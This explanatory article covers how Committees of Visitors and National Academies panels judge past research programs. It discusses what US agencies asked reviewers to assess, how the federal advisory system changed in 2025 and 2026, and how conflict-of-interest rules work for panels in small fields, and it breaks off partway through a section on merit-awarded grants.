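# Expert panel reviews and committees of visitors for judging past research programs

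## What expert panel reviews are and where they are used

In an expert panel review, a temporary group of outside specialists judges a research program, finished or still running, for the organisation that funded it. Funders use these panels because research rarely produces a number, like profit or exam scores, that shows whether the money did any good. The general American term is program review. It covers a whole set of funded projects and how the funder invited proposals, chose reviewers, selected projects and monitored them. The best-known versions are the Committee of Visitors (COV), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy (DOE) have used for years, and the reviews of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government.

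For example, a COV of thirteen people from universities, colleges and one research institute met from June 28 to July 1, 2022, to review the NSF division that funds research on whole organisms. The division had decided on 3,879 proposals over the previous four fiscal years. Its staff drew a stratified random sample that included every program and type of proposal, and gave the visitors 276 files, made up of 90 awards and 186 refusals. Each file, which NSF calls a jacket, holds one proposal with its reviews, the decision and the reasons. Under NSF's guidance, members get access to the files about four weeks before they meet, so they do a good deal of reading on their own beforehand.

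The public report from this review, NSF (2022), mixes praise with fairly specific criticism. The visitors found that 93% of proposals had gone to outside reviewers, with an average of 4.7 reviews each, which they thought about right. They also found that reviewers wrote far more about a project's scientific merit than about its benefit to society, by roughly ten to one, and that some covered the benefit to society in one sentence. Some members worried that very few or very many reviews might hurt a proposal's chances, and the committee suggested that the division check. NSF had asked the committee how well the division handled proposals, not what the biologists went on to discover.

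A committee of visitors (COV) does a different job from the peer reviewers of a proposal, although the same scientists often do both. Peer reviewers read a proposal for future work and advise on whether to fund it. NSF's astronomy panels, for instance, have about 250 members and were expected to recommend about $94 million in grants in one year (Federal Register, 2026). After the money has been distributed, a COV reads the peer reviews and examines how the program officer (the funder's employee who picks the reviewers and recommends which proposals to fund) used their advice. It cannot reverse any decision, but it can notice patterns that a single file would not show, such as a program repeatedly using the same few reviewers.

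### Committees of Visitors

NSF has used COVs since the 1970s, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Committees of Visitors* (2003). For about the first two decades, they did process reviews, which checked how programs solicited, judged, chose and monitored proposals. In fiscal year 1999 NSF added results reviews, which judged what the funded work had achieved, because a 1993 law on government performance required agencies to show progress towards stated goals.

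The audit also reports that NSF convened 18 COVs in fiscal year 2001, which together covered 92 of its roughly 220 programs. Each had between 5 and 25 outside experts and met for one to three days. NSF spent about $471,000 on the members' pay and travel, or some $26,000 per committee, and estimated that its own staff put in more than 11,000 hours. Most of the effort therefore fell on the people under review. Some program managers told the auditors that preparing for a visit was arduous but forced them to look at their program as a whole, and one found gaps in the program's coverage by doing so. The auditors also saw a benefit in letting the scientific community inspect decisions that NSF otherwise makes in private.

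NSF's description of a COV's job no longer includes judging results. In 2004 NSF still asked COVs to comment on how its grantees' work had served the agency's goals. NSF's *Committee of Visitors (COV) Reporting Subgroup* describes a group assigned a few years later to search three years of COV reports for signs of progress in discovery, learning and research infrastructure. The current page, NSF's *Committees of Visitors*, mentions only the quality of program operations and the handling of proposals. A favourable COV report from recent years is therefore decent evidence that a program treated applicants competently, but much weaker evidence that the research was good. The interval between reviews has also lengthened, from about three years to about four.

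DOE's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics, chemistry and large research facilities, also adopted committees of visitors. Its reviews are somewhat broader because DOE asks visitors to assess the quality of the resulting portfolio as well as the process. The office's *Committees of Visitors (ARCHIVE)* requires a visit to each part of a program at least once every five years. The visit lasts two or three days and usually covers three years of decisions, including refusals, across universities, national laboratories and industry.

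A COV has traditionally reported to a standing advisory committee, as one of its subcommittees, rather than to the officials whose work it inspects. The advisory committee is a group of outside scientists who meet a few times a year to advise one part of an agency. At NSF, each directorate (one of the large departments into which the agency divides its programs) had such a committee, which met twice a year and approved the COV reports in its area, according to NSF's *Performance Assessment* page of the late 2000s. The advisory committees also helped choose the visitors. When a COV inspected NSF's Arctic programs in September 2013, the Arctic research consortium ARCUS wrote that directorate advisory committees selected the members. The 2022 biology panel included a liaison from the biology directorate's advisory committee.

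DOE described the steps in more detail. The COV presented its report at a public meeting of the full advisory committee, which could amend the report before accepting it. The accepted report then went to the director of the Office of Science and to the public, and a deputy director had to respond in writing within 30 days. Having a committee of scientists between the visitors and the program's managers makes it harder for the managers to suppress an unwelcome finding. The visitors still depend on the agency in some respects, because its staff write most of the questions, assemble the data and in many cases draw the sample of files.

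The arrangement also has a legal reason. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups of outsiders who advise federal agencies to have charters, balanced membership and, as a rule, open meetings. A subcommittee that reports to a chartered committee generally does not need its own charter or have to meet in public. This suits a COV because its members examine confidential reviews and rejected applications.

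### Reviews by the National Academies

A National Academies review is more independent of the funder. An agency, sometimes under orders from Congress, pays the Academies under contract to do a study. In 2000, for example, Congress told the agencies with the largest small-business research programs to commission a study of those programs from the Academies. The Academies choose the panel, run its meetings and send its draft to other outside reviewers before publishing it. The agency helps write the charge, which sets out the questions the panel must answer, but may not manage the panel's work.

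Such a study usually takes a year or more, while a COV takes days. It has no fixed schedule and happens when someone requests and pays for it. The panel tends to look at results and strategy, and seldom works through hundreds of individual files. The Academies are perhaps better known for their decadal surveys, in which astronomers, planetary scientists and others set out what their field should do over the next ten years. The purpose of these surveys is to set priorities, though they may also include judgements of past programs.

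### The small-field problem

Both forms rest on the assumption that a funder can find people who understand the work well enough to judge it and have little personal stake in the result. This is roughly true in a large discipline. A funder that can call on 250 astronomers for its proposal panels could exclude several dozen for conflicts of interest and still fill a committee of twelve.

Suppose only eighty people can follow a field's technical papers closely. The funder under review pays thirty of them. Another twenty-five have written papers with those thirty or work alongside them, and fifteen more have applied for the same money and failed to get it. That leaves ten, some of whom will be too busy and some of whom will have built their careers on a rival approach. Nearly everyone who knows enough to judge the work has something to gain or lose. Here, a small field means a research area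 where the usual conflict rules would exclude most of the people able to judge the work. The number of funders matters as well as the number of researchers, so a field of five hundred with a single funder may be worse off than a field of two hundred with six.

DOE's rules for COVs show how hard it is to find reviewers who are both expert and independent of the funder, even in subjects that are not especially small. The DOE Office of Science says that members are to be familiar with DOE's research programs and that "a significant fraction" of them do not receive DOE funding, which means that others do. In some branches of physics, a panel with no DOE-funded members would consist of people who had not worked in the subject for some time.

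A reviewer can have a conflict of interest or a bias, and the two call for different treatment. A conflict of interest is a current interest, usually financial or institutional, that the panel's work could affect, such as a grant from the program or a job at a university that has one. A bias is a leaning that comes from someone's views, training or intellectual camp, with no interest at stake. For example, a retired physicist with no grants who has always thought the program's central idea a dead end has a bias but no conflict. If a young researcher's salary depends on the program but she has no settled opinion of it, she has a conflict and may have no bias.

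An appointing body can use a questionnaire to look for conflicts of interest. NSF has COV members sign a form stating that they have read a list of the affiliations and relationships that could bar them from particular matters. The usual remedy for a conflict is recusal, which means the member does not read about, discuss or vote on the matter. Recusal does little for bias, because all competent reviewers have opinions, but an appointing body can choose members whose opinions differ. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires committees to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", as quoted on the DOE Office of Science's *Federal Advisory Committee* page.

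A panel can meet the standard for conflicts of interest but fail the one for balance, or the reverse. Both standards came up in a recent dispute over the government's vaccine advisory panel, which does not review programs but falls under the same law. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members, claiming that conflicts of interest plagued the panel. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the replacements, ruling that Kennedy's selections probably broke the requirement of balance in expertise and viewpoint, according to *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*, a *Nature* analysis reprinted in *Scientific American*.

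### The American system in 2026

Much of the review system described above has changed since early 2025, and parts of it no longer exist. In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut back their advisory committees. In April NSF emailed members to say that their committees had "fulfilled the purposes for which they were established", according to *NSF Terminates Grants and Dismantles Advisory Committees* by FABBS, an association of behavioural and brain science societies. Scientific American reported that NSF ended 14 of its 52 committees that year.

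NSF kept nearly all the panels that review grant applications but abolished most of the committees that advised its directorates. Those advisory committees used to receive and approve COV reports. A Federal Register list from May 2026 shows 38 remaining committees, of which 34 are proposal review panels. The other four are a prize committee, a committee on equal opportunities, one on astronomy and astrophysics, and the advisory committee for the technology and innovation directorate. The biology committee whose liaison sat with the 2022 visitors is not on the list.

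NSF still describes COVs in the present tense. Its current page gives the four-year interval and an email address for inspecting the records, but doesn't identify the body the visitors report to. Neither that page nor the press accounts of the abolitions show whether any NSF COV has met since April 2025. On a four-year cycle, the division visited in June 2022 was due for another review in mid-2026.

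If NSF convenes a COV for a directorate without an advisory committee, it will have to attach the COV to another parent committee or give it its own charter. It might use one of the surviving proposal panels as the parent, but the visitors would then report to a group whose work they were reviewing. Letting them advise NSF directly, with no charter, looks risky after a recent case at DOE. In 2025 the energy secretary picked five researchers, all critics of the scientific consensus on climate change, to write a report outside the advisory committee rules. Two advocacy groups sued, and a court ruled in their favour in January 2026, according to Scientific American. Attaching a COV to a parent committee also takes more paperwork now. An agency that wants to create a subcommittee with members from outside the parent committee, as most COVs have, must first consult the General Services Administration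 and justify the need in writing.

A year later, on April 24, 2026, the White House dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which Congress created in 1950 to oversee NSF and to advise the President and Congress. Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* reported that the members received no explanation at the time. A spokesperson later cited a 2021 Supreme Court case that, the White House argued, raised doubts about members who serve without Senate confirmation. COVs reported to the directorates' advisory committees, not to the Board, so the dismissals did not cut their reporting line again. But the Board had approved the two criteria that COVs use to check NSF's reviews, scientific merit and benefit to society, and it was the only body of outside scientists with formal authority over the whole agency.

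DOE instead merged the six committees that advised its Office of Science. Each covered one broad field, and they were established between 1967 and 1999. DOE terminated all six in early August 2025 and on September 30 announced a single Office of Science Advisory Committee to replace them (McKenzie, 2025, *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees*, American Institute of Physics). The under secretary for science appoints the new committee's members, who number about twenty.

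On paper, DOE has kept its reporting line. The DOE Office of Science's *Advisory Committee Charter* tasks the new committee with periodic, independent reviews of the programs the office funds. Subcommittees must bring their advice to the full committee and may not report directly to DOE, and the full committee reports to the director of the Office of Science. The office also states that the director "will charge" the committee to assemble COVs "on a regular basis", but does not mention the old five-year limit.

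It is unclear whether the new committee has assembled any COVs. Before the committee's first meeting, at the end of March 2026, Gil (2026), the under secretary, wrote to its chair to announce three subcommittees: one to rank proposed research facilities, one on DOE's Genesis Mission and one on quantum information science. None of these is a COV. The DOE Office of Science's *Agenda* (2026) for July 17 lists updates from the same three subcommittees, and the facilities group planned to deliver its report in November. None of these documents mentions a COV at work under the new committee. This is only weak evidence that the visits have lapsed, because the old rule allowed a program visited in 2024 to wait until 2029 for its next visit.

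The merger also changes who reads a COV's report before it becomes official. Juan Meza, an applied mathematician who sat on DOE's former committee for scientific computing, wondered to Scientific American how good advice could be from people with only a passing knowledge of some of the areas. The committee's chair, the physicist Persis Drell, said she understood such worries and wanted to reassure researchers that the committee was listening. COVs lose less expertise than Meza's remark might suggest, because the visitors can still be specialists. The loss is in the committee's review of their report. A committee of twenty covering six fields has about three people per field, and three people are less likely than a full committee of specialists to notice that a report is too favorable or clearly wrong. They are also less likely to be friends, rivals or fellow grantees of the people it concerns.

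After the Commerce Department ended the Census Bureau's scientific committee in March 2025, its members formed an independent committee and published their recommendations. A COV could not do the same, because the rejected proposals and confidential reviews it needs belong to the agency. The National Academies still appoint their own panels, and NASA's science chief, Nicola Fox, has cited their decadal surveys as a sign that NASA still hears from scientists. But these panels also depend on the agency for access to its files, and usually for the contract that starts the study.

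## Deciding what the panel should judge

A panel's findings depend heavily on the questions in its charge. The National Science Board's *The Role of Committees of Visitors in Merit Review* (2017), a set of slides by NSF staff, lists the comments that COVs made most often. Visitors typically wrote that the review process was of high quality, NSF's staff did excellent work, and the programs needed more money. They also found the written reviews uneven, wanted refused applicants to get more advice, and thought that many people misunderstood the criterion on benefit to society. The comment about money would probably appear under any charge, since the visitors come from the fields that would receive it. But none of the comments is about what the funded scientists discovered, and by 2017 NSF had stopped asking about that.

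### What NSF asked in 2008

NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2008* dates from when COVs still judged both process and results. Part A covered the integrity and efficiency of NSF's decisions, and Part B covered what the funded work had achieved. Part C was a short section for comments on gaps, agency-wide problems and the COV process.

Most of the questions in Part A were narrow:

- Do individual reviewers give substantive comments to explain their assessment?
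- Does the file contain the reasons for the award or refusal, and did the applicant receive them?
- Did the program use reviewers with appropriate expertise?
- Did it recognize and resolve conflicts of interest?
- Was the time to decision appropriate? (NSF aimed to tell 70% of applicants within six months.)

Visitors answered questions like these with yes, no, "data not available" or "not applicable", and then added comments. NSF named the record that held the answer to nearly every question, usually the files, so two visitors who disagreed could check the same file.

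Part A also covered the portfolio, the whole set of awards. Visitors judged whether it had an appropriate balance of risky projects, new investigators, disciplines and regions, and whether it was relevant to national priorities. They also commented on the overall quality of the projects. NSF pointed them to the files and general program information for that question, so they were largely judging how good the projects looked when NSF chose them.

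Part B was much looser. NSF wanted comments on three goals: discovery, learning and research infrastructure. The discovery goal began "Foster research that will advance the frontier of knowledge". Visitors were to describe noteworthy achievements, the collective effect of the funded projects, and what they expected from the current awards. They could include any important advance since the previous visit, however old the grant that funded it. NSF did not ask for yes-or-no answers or name the records to consult, and its own staff picked the "highlights" that visitors were given. It seems unlikely that a committee of scientists would say a program in their own field had not advanced the frontier of knowledge.

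Only Part A required confidential material, so an independent group could attempt a results review from published work, even without the agency's cooperation.

### How NSF stopped asking about results

NSF weakened the results questions in stages before it removed them. In fiscal year 2001 it asked committees to rate each goal and several indicators under it. The NSF Office of Inspector General read 11 of that year's reports and found that one lacked a rating for the goal on people and another lacked one for the goal on tools. All 11 rated the goal on ideas, but each indicator under it was omitted or mishandled in at least three reports. The auditors thought that committees had read the guidance differently or run out of time, and that NSF staff had not pressed them for fear of compromising their independence. About half of the committees' recommendations concerned how NSF reviewed proposals,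 and another quarter concerned program management. By 2008 NSF was asking for comments on results instead of ratings.

The comments were not much use either. The subgroup that NSF set to work in 2008 reviewed 32 COV reports and concluded that "Digging into Part B of COV reports provides very little return." Most committees had put their effort into process. Their sections on results were either too sparse to use or consisted largely of the staff's highlights, which the subgroup's parent committee already had. The subgroup did like one report, on plant genome research, which listed the previous COV's recommendations on infrastructure and what had happened since. The subgroup also thought that achievements the visitors had noticed for themselves might be worth reporting.

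The parent committee, which advised NSF on its performance under the 1993 law, recommended that NSF either enhance Part B or eliminate it. NSF tried to enhance it by rewriting the guidance so that visitors would list achievements and also comment on how the funded work had affected the field (Spencer and Dawes, 2009, *Report of the Advisory Committee for GPRA Performance Assessment*).

This lasted about four years. In September 2012, NSF's web page *Committee of Visitors (COV)* still included comments on outputs and outcomes. ARCUS still mentioned results in its account of the September 2013 visit to NSF's Arctic programs. NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2014*, which covers the fiscal year that began two weeks after that visit, no longer includes the results questions.

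In 2008 NSF described COVs as judging "two areas", process and results. The 2014 template still has "two areas", but someone had deleted results and split the description of process in two to keep the count, so the first area ends mid-phrase, at the word "technical". NSF's current page has a tidier version of the same split. But in its budget text for fiscal year 2021, NSF still described COVs as commenting on outcomes, probably because nobody had updated the sentence.

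NSF does not seem to have published its reasons for dropping the results questions. The advisers' low opinion of Part B is one likely cause. Also, in 2008 NSF told visitors that it used their reports to meet government-wide requirements for performance reporting, but in 2014 it left that statement out. NSF had added the results questions because of a reporting law, and it probably dropped them when it no longer relied on COVs to comply with that law. Neither explanation implies that NSF thought results unimportant or impossible to judge. The questions that failed were very broad, and the people answering them had a few days and a pile of success stories to work with.

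A division can still ask about results. The 2014 template has an optional section on the balance of the portfolio, for which the program states its own goals and writes its own questions, and divisions may add other questions. NSF's *Core Questions and Report Template for FY 2022* (2022) keeps both options, but a program with disappointing results has little reason to ask about them. The 2022 template also cites an internal policy that covers "Program Portfolio Reviews" alongside COVs, so NSF may judge some portfolios separately.

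Since then, there has been some pressure in the other direction. In the months before its dismissal, the National Science Board (2026) called for portfolios that show taxpayers what they are getting for their investment. *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report*, by COSSA, an association of social science organizations, lists a clearer link between portfolios and outcomes among the board's recommendations. COSSA also reported that NSF cut the minimum number of outside reviews per proposal from three to two and made panels optional, starting December 15, 2025.

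That change shows how much the wording of a process question matters. If a COV is asked only to check that staff followed the rules, a program with two reviews per proposal and no panel now passes. In 2008 and 2022, NSF asked whether the review methods were appropriate, which lets visitors say that the rules are too weak. The biologists who visited in 2022, for instance, approved of an average number of reviews per proposal well above the minimum, which was then three.

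### What DOE and NIST ask

DOE kept a question about the research itself but tied it to the award process. Under guidance from the DOE Office of Science (2021), visitors first assessed how well a program solicited, reviewed, recommended and documented proposals and monitored active awards. They then commented on how the award process had affected the portfolio's breadth, depth, and scientific and technical quality. They had to judge these effects within the limits of DOE's mission and available money, so they could not fault a program for leaving out work it could not afford.

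This question is harder than NSF's and more useful. Visitors who find that a program relied on a narrow pool of reviewers must also ask whether it ended up with a narrow set of projects. Some of the evidence DOE suggests is weaker. In its template, DOE suggests that visitors consider the stature of the funded investigators in their fields, but in a small field a scientist's stature may come partly from holding the grant.

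The chair of the advisory committee wrote the charge letter for each visit and could add questions of interest to the program. For example, the charge in the DOE Office of Science's nuclear physics review, *Report from the 2013 Committee of Visitors* (2013), also covered the national and international standing of each part of the portfolio.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science, mostly wants to know about the work. It runs its own laboratories, so there are far fewer outside proposals to check. The National Academies have assembled panels to assess it every year since 1959. For the 2015 round NIST set three criteria:

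- the technical merit of its programs relative to the best comparable programs worldwide;
- the adequacy of the budget, facilities, equipment and staff, as far as these affect technical quality;
- how far the programs achieve their stated objectives and desired impact.

Each criterion makes up for a gap in the others. A laboratory that sets itself easy objectives will meet them, but it will compare poorly with the best in the world. A laboratory that compares poorly may have weak scientists or old equipment, and its managers would respond differently in each case. One drawback of asking about resources is that it encourages the panel to ask for more money.

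### Quality, relevance and leadership

*Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (National Academies, 1999) gives the fullest account of which experts can judge what. A committee on science policy wrote it to advise agencies on how to meet the 1993 law's requirement for yearly reports. Some people had told the committee that agencies could measure the useful outcomes of all research annually, in numbers. Others had said this was hopeless for basic research, and that agencies could do no better than submit something that looked like a measurement, such as a list of the year's top 100 discoveries.

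The committee rejected both. It agreed that nobody can measure the usefulness of basic research year by year, because the uses are too unpredictable and may take decades to appear. Its example was research on atomic structure before the Second World War, which eventually contributed to the Global Positioning System (GPS). Agencies should therefore judge practical outcomes by looking back over a long period. The committee argued that they could apply three tests to basic research still in progress, each with its own kind of judge.

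**Quality** means how good the work is compared with other work in the field. The committee wanted peers to judge this, since they know the field well enough to assess the research itself.

**Relevance** is whether the program's research addresses subjects that matter to the agency's mission. The committee preferred to have potential users of the research judge this, together with experts from related fields.

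**Leadership** means that the work is at the forefront of knowledge internationally. The judges should be an international panel whose members have the stature and breadth of view to compare research across countries.

The committee believed that these tests are good predictors of eventual usefulness, but its own example shows how little they predict about any particular use. It said a review of one year of early atomic research might have found high quality and world leadership but no hint of satellite navigation. A good score on all three tests is therefore a reason to keep funding a program, but not evidence that anything practical will come of it.

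Applied research is easier to judge because it has a stated purpose. The committee noted that if DOE wanted cheaper solar energy, it could check each year whether the research was lowering the cost of solar cells. Judging applied research still takes technical knowledge, but the committee also wanted the views of potential users, who can say whether they could use the product.

The committee recommended that panels try to balance the most knowledgeable people with the most independent ones. A funder can do this in a large field without giving up much knowledge or independence, but in a small field the most knowledgeable people are the grantees and their rivals.

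### Splitting the charge in a small field

A funder can ease this conflict by giving different questions to different people. In the field of eighty people described earlier, only ten have no tie to the program. If a twelve-person panel is simply asked to judge the program, every member has to understand the technical papers. At least two members will then have a stake even if all ten people without ties agree to serve, and realistically nine or ten will. But scientists who have run grant programs in other subjects can judge most of the process. Users of the research can judge much of its relevance, with help from adjacent experts, who come from a nearby discipline and can follow the work but have no stake in the field. That leaves technical quality, which perhaps four insiders could assess.

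Splitting the charge limits what panelists' conflicts of interest can affect, though the conflicts remain. The four insiders would not judge whether the funder had treated applicants fairly, a question on which grantees and rejected applicants both have strong feelings. They also would not decide whether the whole field deserves support, since nearly everyone in it has an interest in saying yes.

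Outsiders will need some help even with judging the process. They can see that a reviewer called a method unworkable and that the program officer never replied, but they often cannot tell whether the reviewer was right, or whether someone with an impressive title knew the topic. Judging relevance can also require technical knowledge. Potential users know which problems they need solved, but specialists may disagree about whether a theoretical result bears on one of those problems.

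The leadership test works least well in a small field. Foreign experts are the obvious judges, but if only eighty people in the world do the work, many of those experts will be the grantees' co-authors. If one funder pays for most of the work worldwide, its program leads the world almost by default. The funder would learn more by comparing the program with other approaches to the same problem.

One objection to focusing on process is that a sound process can still fund work that leads nowhere. If a program's reviewers and applicants all shared a mistaken assumption, the files would show careful reviews, clear reasons, prompt decisions and no conflicts of interest, and the money would still be wasted. This is more likely in a small field, where reviewers and applicants may have trained in the same few groups.

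Defenders of process review reasonably reply that nobody can say after three or four years what most basic research will lead to, so a panel that tries will end up rewarding luck or good publicity. In a follow-up to the 1999 report, the National Academies said that "we do not know how to measure knowledge while it is being generated". A funder can also act on a finding about process, for example by recruiting better reviewers the next year, but it cannot do much about a disappointing discovery. NSF has already tried adding broad questions about results to a short visit, and got very little from them.

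The reply works for practical outcomes but not for technical quality. An expert may be able to tell that an experiment was badly designed without knowing whether its finding will ever be useful. NSF therefore dropped more than the argument justifies. A small field has particular reason to keep a question about quality, because process questions are least likely to expose a mistake that everyone in the field shares. Insiders may not see the mistake either, so at least one of the people judging quality should come from a rival approach. Once someone has identified the assumption behind it, outsiders can count how many of the funded projects depend on that assumption and check whether the program rejected projects that did not.

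That last check requires the files, because published results show only what the program paid for. This is one reason not to replace process review entirely with results review. As the National Academies recommended in 1999, practical outcomes can wait for a separate review much later, when more of the evidence will be available and fewer of the people involved will still depend on the grants.

### Rewriting a vague charge

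Suppose a foundation has spent five years funding forty projects on forecasting eruptions from volcanic gases, hoping to give observatories several days' warning. Now it wants a panel to "assess the program's success". That request is too vague to be much use to the panel, because success could mean fair decisions, good science, finished projects or better warnings. Members would have to pick a meaning, and those with a stake would prefer the one that suits them. The foundation could ask five questions instead.

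| Question | Evidence | Who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| In a sample of funded and refused proposals, did at least three qualified reviewers without conflicts assess each one, and does the file explain the decision? | The files | Scientists from other fields who have run grant reviews, with one gas specialist to check the reviewers' expertise |
| Which obstacles to useful warnings did the projects work on, and which did the program neglect? | The list of awards and refusals; the observatories' own accounts of what they need | Observatory staff, civil protection officials and earthquake scientists |
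| Did the projects deliver the instruments, data and software they promised, and if not, why not? | Proposals compared with final reports, and the products themselves | Engineers and data specialists from nearby fields |
| Are the main findings technically sound, and how do they compare with the best work elsewhere? | Papers and data from a sample of projects | Volcanic gas specialists, most of whom will have ties to the program, with a statistician |
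| Has any observatory changed how it issues warnings because of this work? | Warning procedures before and after; interviews | Observatories, including some that the foundation never funded |

Only the question about technical soundness depends mainly on insiders, and even there an outsider can do part of the work. If a project reports that its method predicted eight eruptions out of ten, a statistician who knows no volcanic chemistry can still ask how many false alarms it raised.

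The separate answers may well support different verdicts on the program. It might have treated applicants fairly, delivered every instrument and shown convincingly that gases give only a few hours' warning. A geochemist could call that a success and an official who needs days to evacuate a town could call it a failure, and both would be right about the facts. The foundation should also say in the charge how it will interpret a "no" from the observatories. Five years is a short time for a new method to reach daily use, so a "no" would count heavily against a project that had promised a working system but hardly at all against one that set out to understand how gas moves through rock.

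None of the five questions covers whether the foundation should have bought more seismometers instead. A panel that has studied only the gas program can't judge that well, and its gas specialists have an obvious interest in the answer. The foundation would need a different panel for that question, one asked to compare several ways of forecasting eruptions.

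## Deciding who counts as conflicted

Once a funder has written the charge, it has to decide which experts have too much at stake to judge the program. NSF, DOE and the National Academies each list the ties that count as conflicts of interest, and the lists differ on some fairly basic cases, such as scientists who hold grants from the program under review. DOE's guidance would let such scientists fill most of the seats on a committee of visitors. The Academies would probably have kept them off a committee under their 2003 policy, but might well appoint them under their current rules.

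### Three lists of ties

NSF's visitors sign the same form as the panelists who judge proposals. The January 2026 version lists eleven kinds of ties to an institution and seven to a person. The DOE Office of Science attached a shorter list to its 2021 guidance, with much the same content. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) gives the fullest account of their approach, but they have since replaced it. Candidates for their study committees now fill in the *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form* (January 2025 version).

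At NSF and DOE, most ties affect one file at a time. A visitor who finds a recent co-author's name on a file stops and reports it, and normally someone else reads that file. At the Academies, any tie on their list can keep a person off the committee altogether.

| Tie | NSF form (2026) | DOE guidance and form (2021) | National Academies (2003 policy, 2025 form) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Current employer, or any within 12 months | Current employer; anyone who worked at the same institution within 12 months | Current employer, if the committee's work could affect its finances; the 2025 form adds disclosure of employers from the past five years |
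| Co-author | Within 48 months; co-editor within 24 months | Within 4 years | No mention for program reviews |
| Thesis adviser or student | Ever | Ever | No mention |
| Grantee of the program | No mention | May serve, but ideally at least 25% of members have no direct support from the program | 2003: a conflict if the review could affect the grant. 2025: exempt if the grant was merit-based and unrestricted |
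| Pending applicant | No mention | May not serve at all | 2003: an expected renewal counts. 2025: no mention |
| Competitor | No mention | No mention | 2003: a possible conflict when advising on awards. 2025: no mention |
| Holder of a public position | No mention | No mention | 2003: usually a bias, not a conflict. 2025: must disclose it |

A relationship that gets "no mention" in an agency's rules can still be a conflict. NSF's visitors count as "special" government employees, and federal criminal law forbids them to work on a matter in which they or their employer has a financial interest. A visitor therefore can't judge her own grant, even though NSF does not list grantees as a category. NSF and DOE also have a general test, roughly whether a reasonable person who knew about a relationship would question the visitor's impartiality. That test works only if visitors think of the relationship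 themselves and report it.

NSF treats financial interests more strictly than friendship or collaboration. Under NSF's *Exhibit II-2*, a list in its guide for applicants, someone with a financial interest in a proposal cannot review it without a waiver. NSF says only that it "may" bar a relative, a collaborator or a former student from reviewing. According to FASEB's *Comments of the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology* (2026), NSF is replacing the whole guide, so the wording could soon change.

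The employer rule is the bluntest. A geologist at a large state university may never have met the chemist across campus whose grant is in the file, but the law treats the university's financial interest as the geologist's own. DOE's version also covers people who have changed employers, so two scientists who worked at the same laboratory until ten months ago still have a possible conflict over each other's proposals. This makes some sense in a small field, where a laboratory's former staff may well be the only people elsewhere who know its methods, and may still have friends or grudges there.

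NSF has gone further for grant panels. The Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2026) reports that, from August 3, 2026, an institutional conflict with a single proposal was to keep a reviewer off the whole panel. Previously, the reviewer could sit out that one discussion. The society did not mention COVs. If NSF applied the same rule to them, it would struggle to appoint anyone from a big research university, because a national sample as large as the one the biology visitors had in 2022 is likely to include at least one proposal from most large universities. To appoint people from these universities, NSF would have to choose the visitors first and then leave their universities out of the sample, so the committee would not review proposals from some of the program's largest grantees.

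The time limits are rather arbitrary. Someone who supervised a grantee's thesis in 1995 and has hardly spoken to him since counts as permanently conflicted, while someone who wrote ten papers with him and stopped five years ago doesn't count as conflicted at all. But program staff can check thesis supervision and coauthorship in public records, which helps in a small field, where they know everyone and may be tempted to decide from memory who is close to whom.

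The IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, decided against rigid standards. It reasons that the most competent people in a field often hold several positions, any of which might look like a conflict, and that a panel may need the knowledge that comes with them. This describes most small fields fairly well. A fixed list of conflicts can be wrong, but it applies the same rules to everyone. Without one, somebody has to judge each case, and in a small field that person usually works for the funder or belongs to the field.

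### Judging one's own work

Nearly all these rules concern ties to other people or to money. Under the 2003 policy, the Academies also would not appoint someone to a committee whose central purpose was "a critical review and evaluation of the individual's own work", or of the work of that person's immediate employer. Such a person could still give the committee information.

The rule depends on the words "central purpose". Members of expert committees often have to discuss their own papers, and the Academies did not ordinarily count this as a conflict. If a committee is reviewing one telescope, the people who built it clearly can't be members. If it is reviewing a program of forty projects, the leader of one could reasonably argue that the committee's purpose is to judge the program, and her project is only a fortieth of it. A program of six projects falls in between. The Academies gave no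 threshold, but a funder could set one, for example by barring anyone whose projects received more than a tenth of the program's money.

The part of the 2003 rule about employers matters more in small fields, where one laboratory may have done a third of the funded work. That laboratory's whole staff would arguably have to stay off the panel, including people who had nothing to do with the program.

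DOE has a narrower rule of the same kind, which bars visitors from examining the review records of any proposal they reviewed, since they would be judging their own reviews. NSF's form has no such item, although a small program may have used most of its potential visitors as reviewers within the past four years.

The own-work rule is especially useful in reviews of finished programs. The Academies defined a conflict as a current interest, so a grant that has ended does not count unless it can still reasonably affect the person's behavior. If a foundation reviews a program three years after closing it, when all the grants have ended, the largest grantee may have no financial conflict. But his reputation still depends on how the panel judges the work. Of the Academies' provisions, only the own-work rule would clearly exclude him from the panel.

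The Academies' rule on reviewing one's own work may no longer exist. The Academies introduced a new policy in September 2021, and their page *Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* now lists separate policies for study committees, workshop planners and oversight boards. Candidates for study committees do not have to answer any question about reviewing their own work. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), which covers the oversight boards, has no own-work clause either. These omissions are moderate evidence that the Academies dropped the rule, but not proof, because the boards do a different job from study committees and staff can see from a candidate's CV whether she worked on the program.

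The financial rules fill part of the gap. In their 2025 policy for oversight boards, the Academies give the example of a study evaluating a federal program. An employee of the contractor that runs the program may not take part even in the board's review of the study's work plan, because the study could affect the contractor's income. The same reasoning would keep the contractor's employees off the study itself, but not a scientist who designed the program and left the contractor two years ago. She would have to disclose the old job and any publications in which she took a position on the main issues, but disclosing these would not bar her. A funder that wants to exclude people like her should write the own-work rule into its own instructions rather than assume that the Academies' current rules include it.

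### Grants awarded on merit

In an appendix to the 2003 policy, the Academies explained how to apply it to program reviews. Staff were to look first at a candidate's relationship to the program under review. A current grant from the program could be a conflict if the review might lead the sponsor to change or end it, or if the candidate expected further funding that the review might increase or put at risk. Possible effects on the candidate's job, employer, clients or patents could also create a conflict, as could paid consulting for the sponsor if it was directly related to the program.

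Most academic scientists hope to renew their grants, and a program review is partly meant to help the sponsor decide what to change. Read literally, the appendix would therefore have excluded nearly every current grantee, unless the Academies declared the conflict unavoidable and published it.

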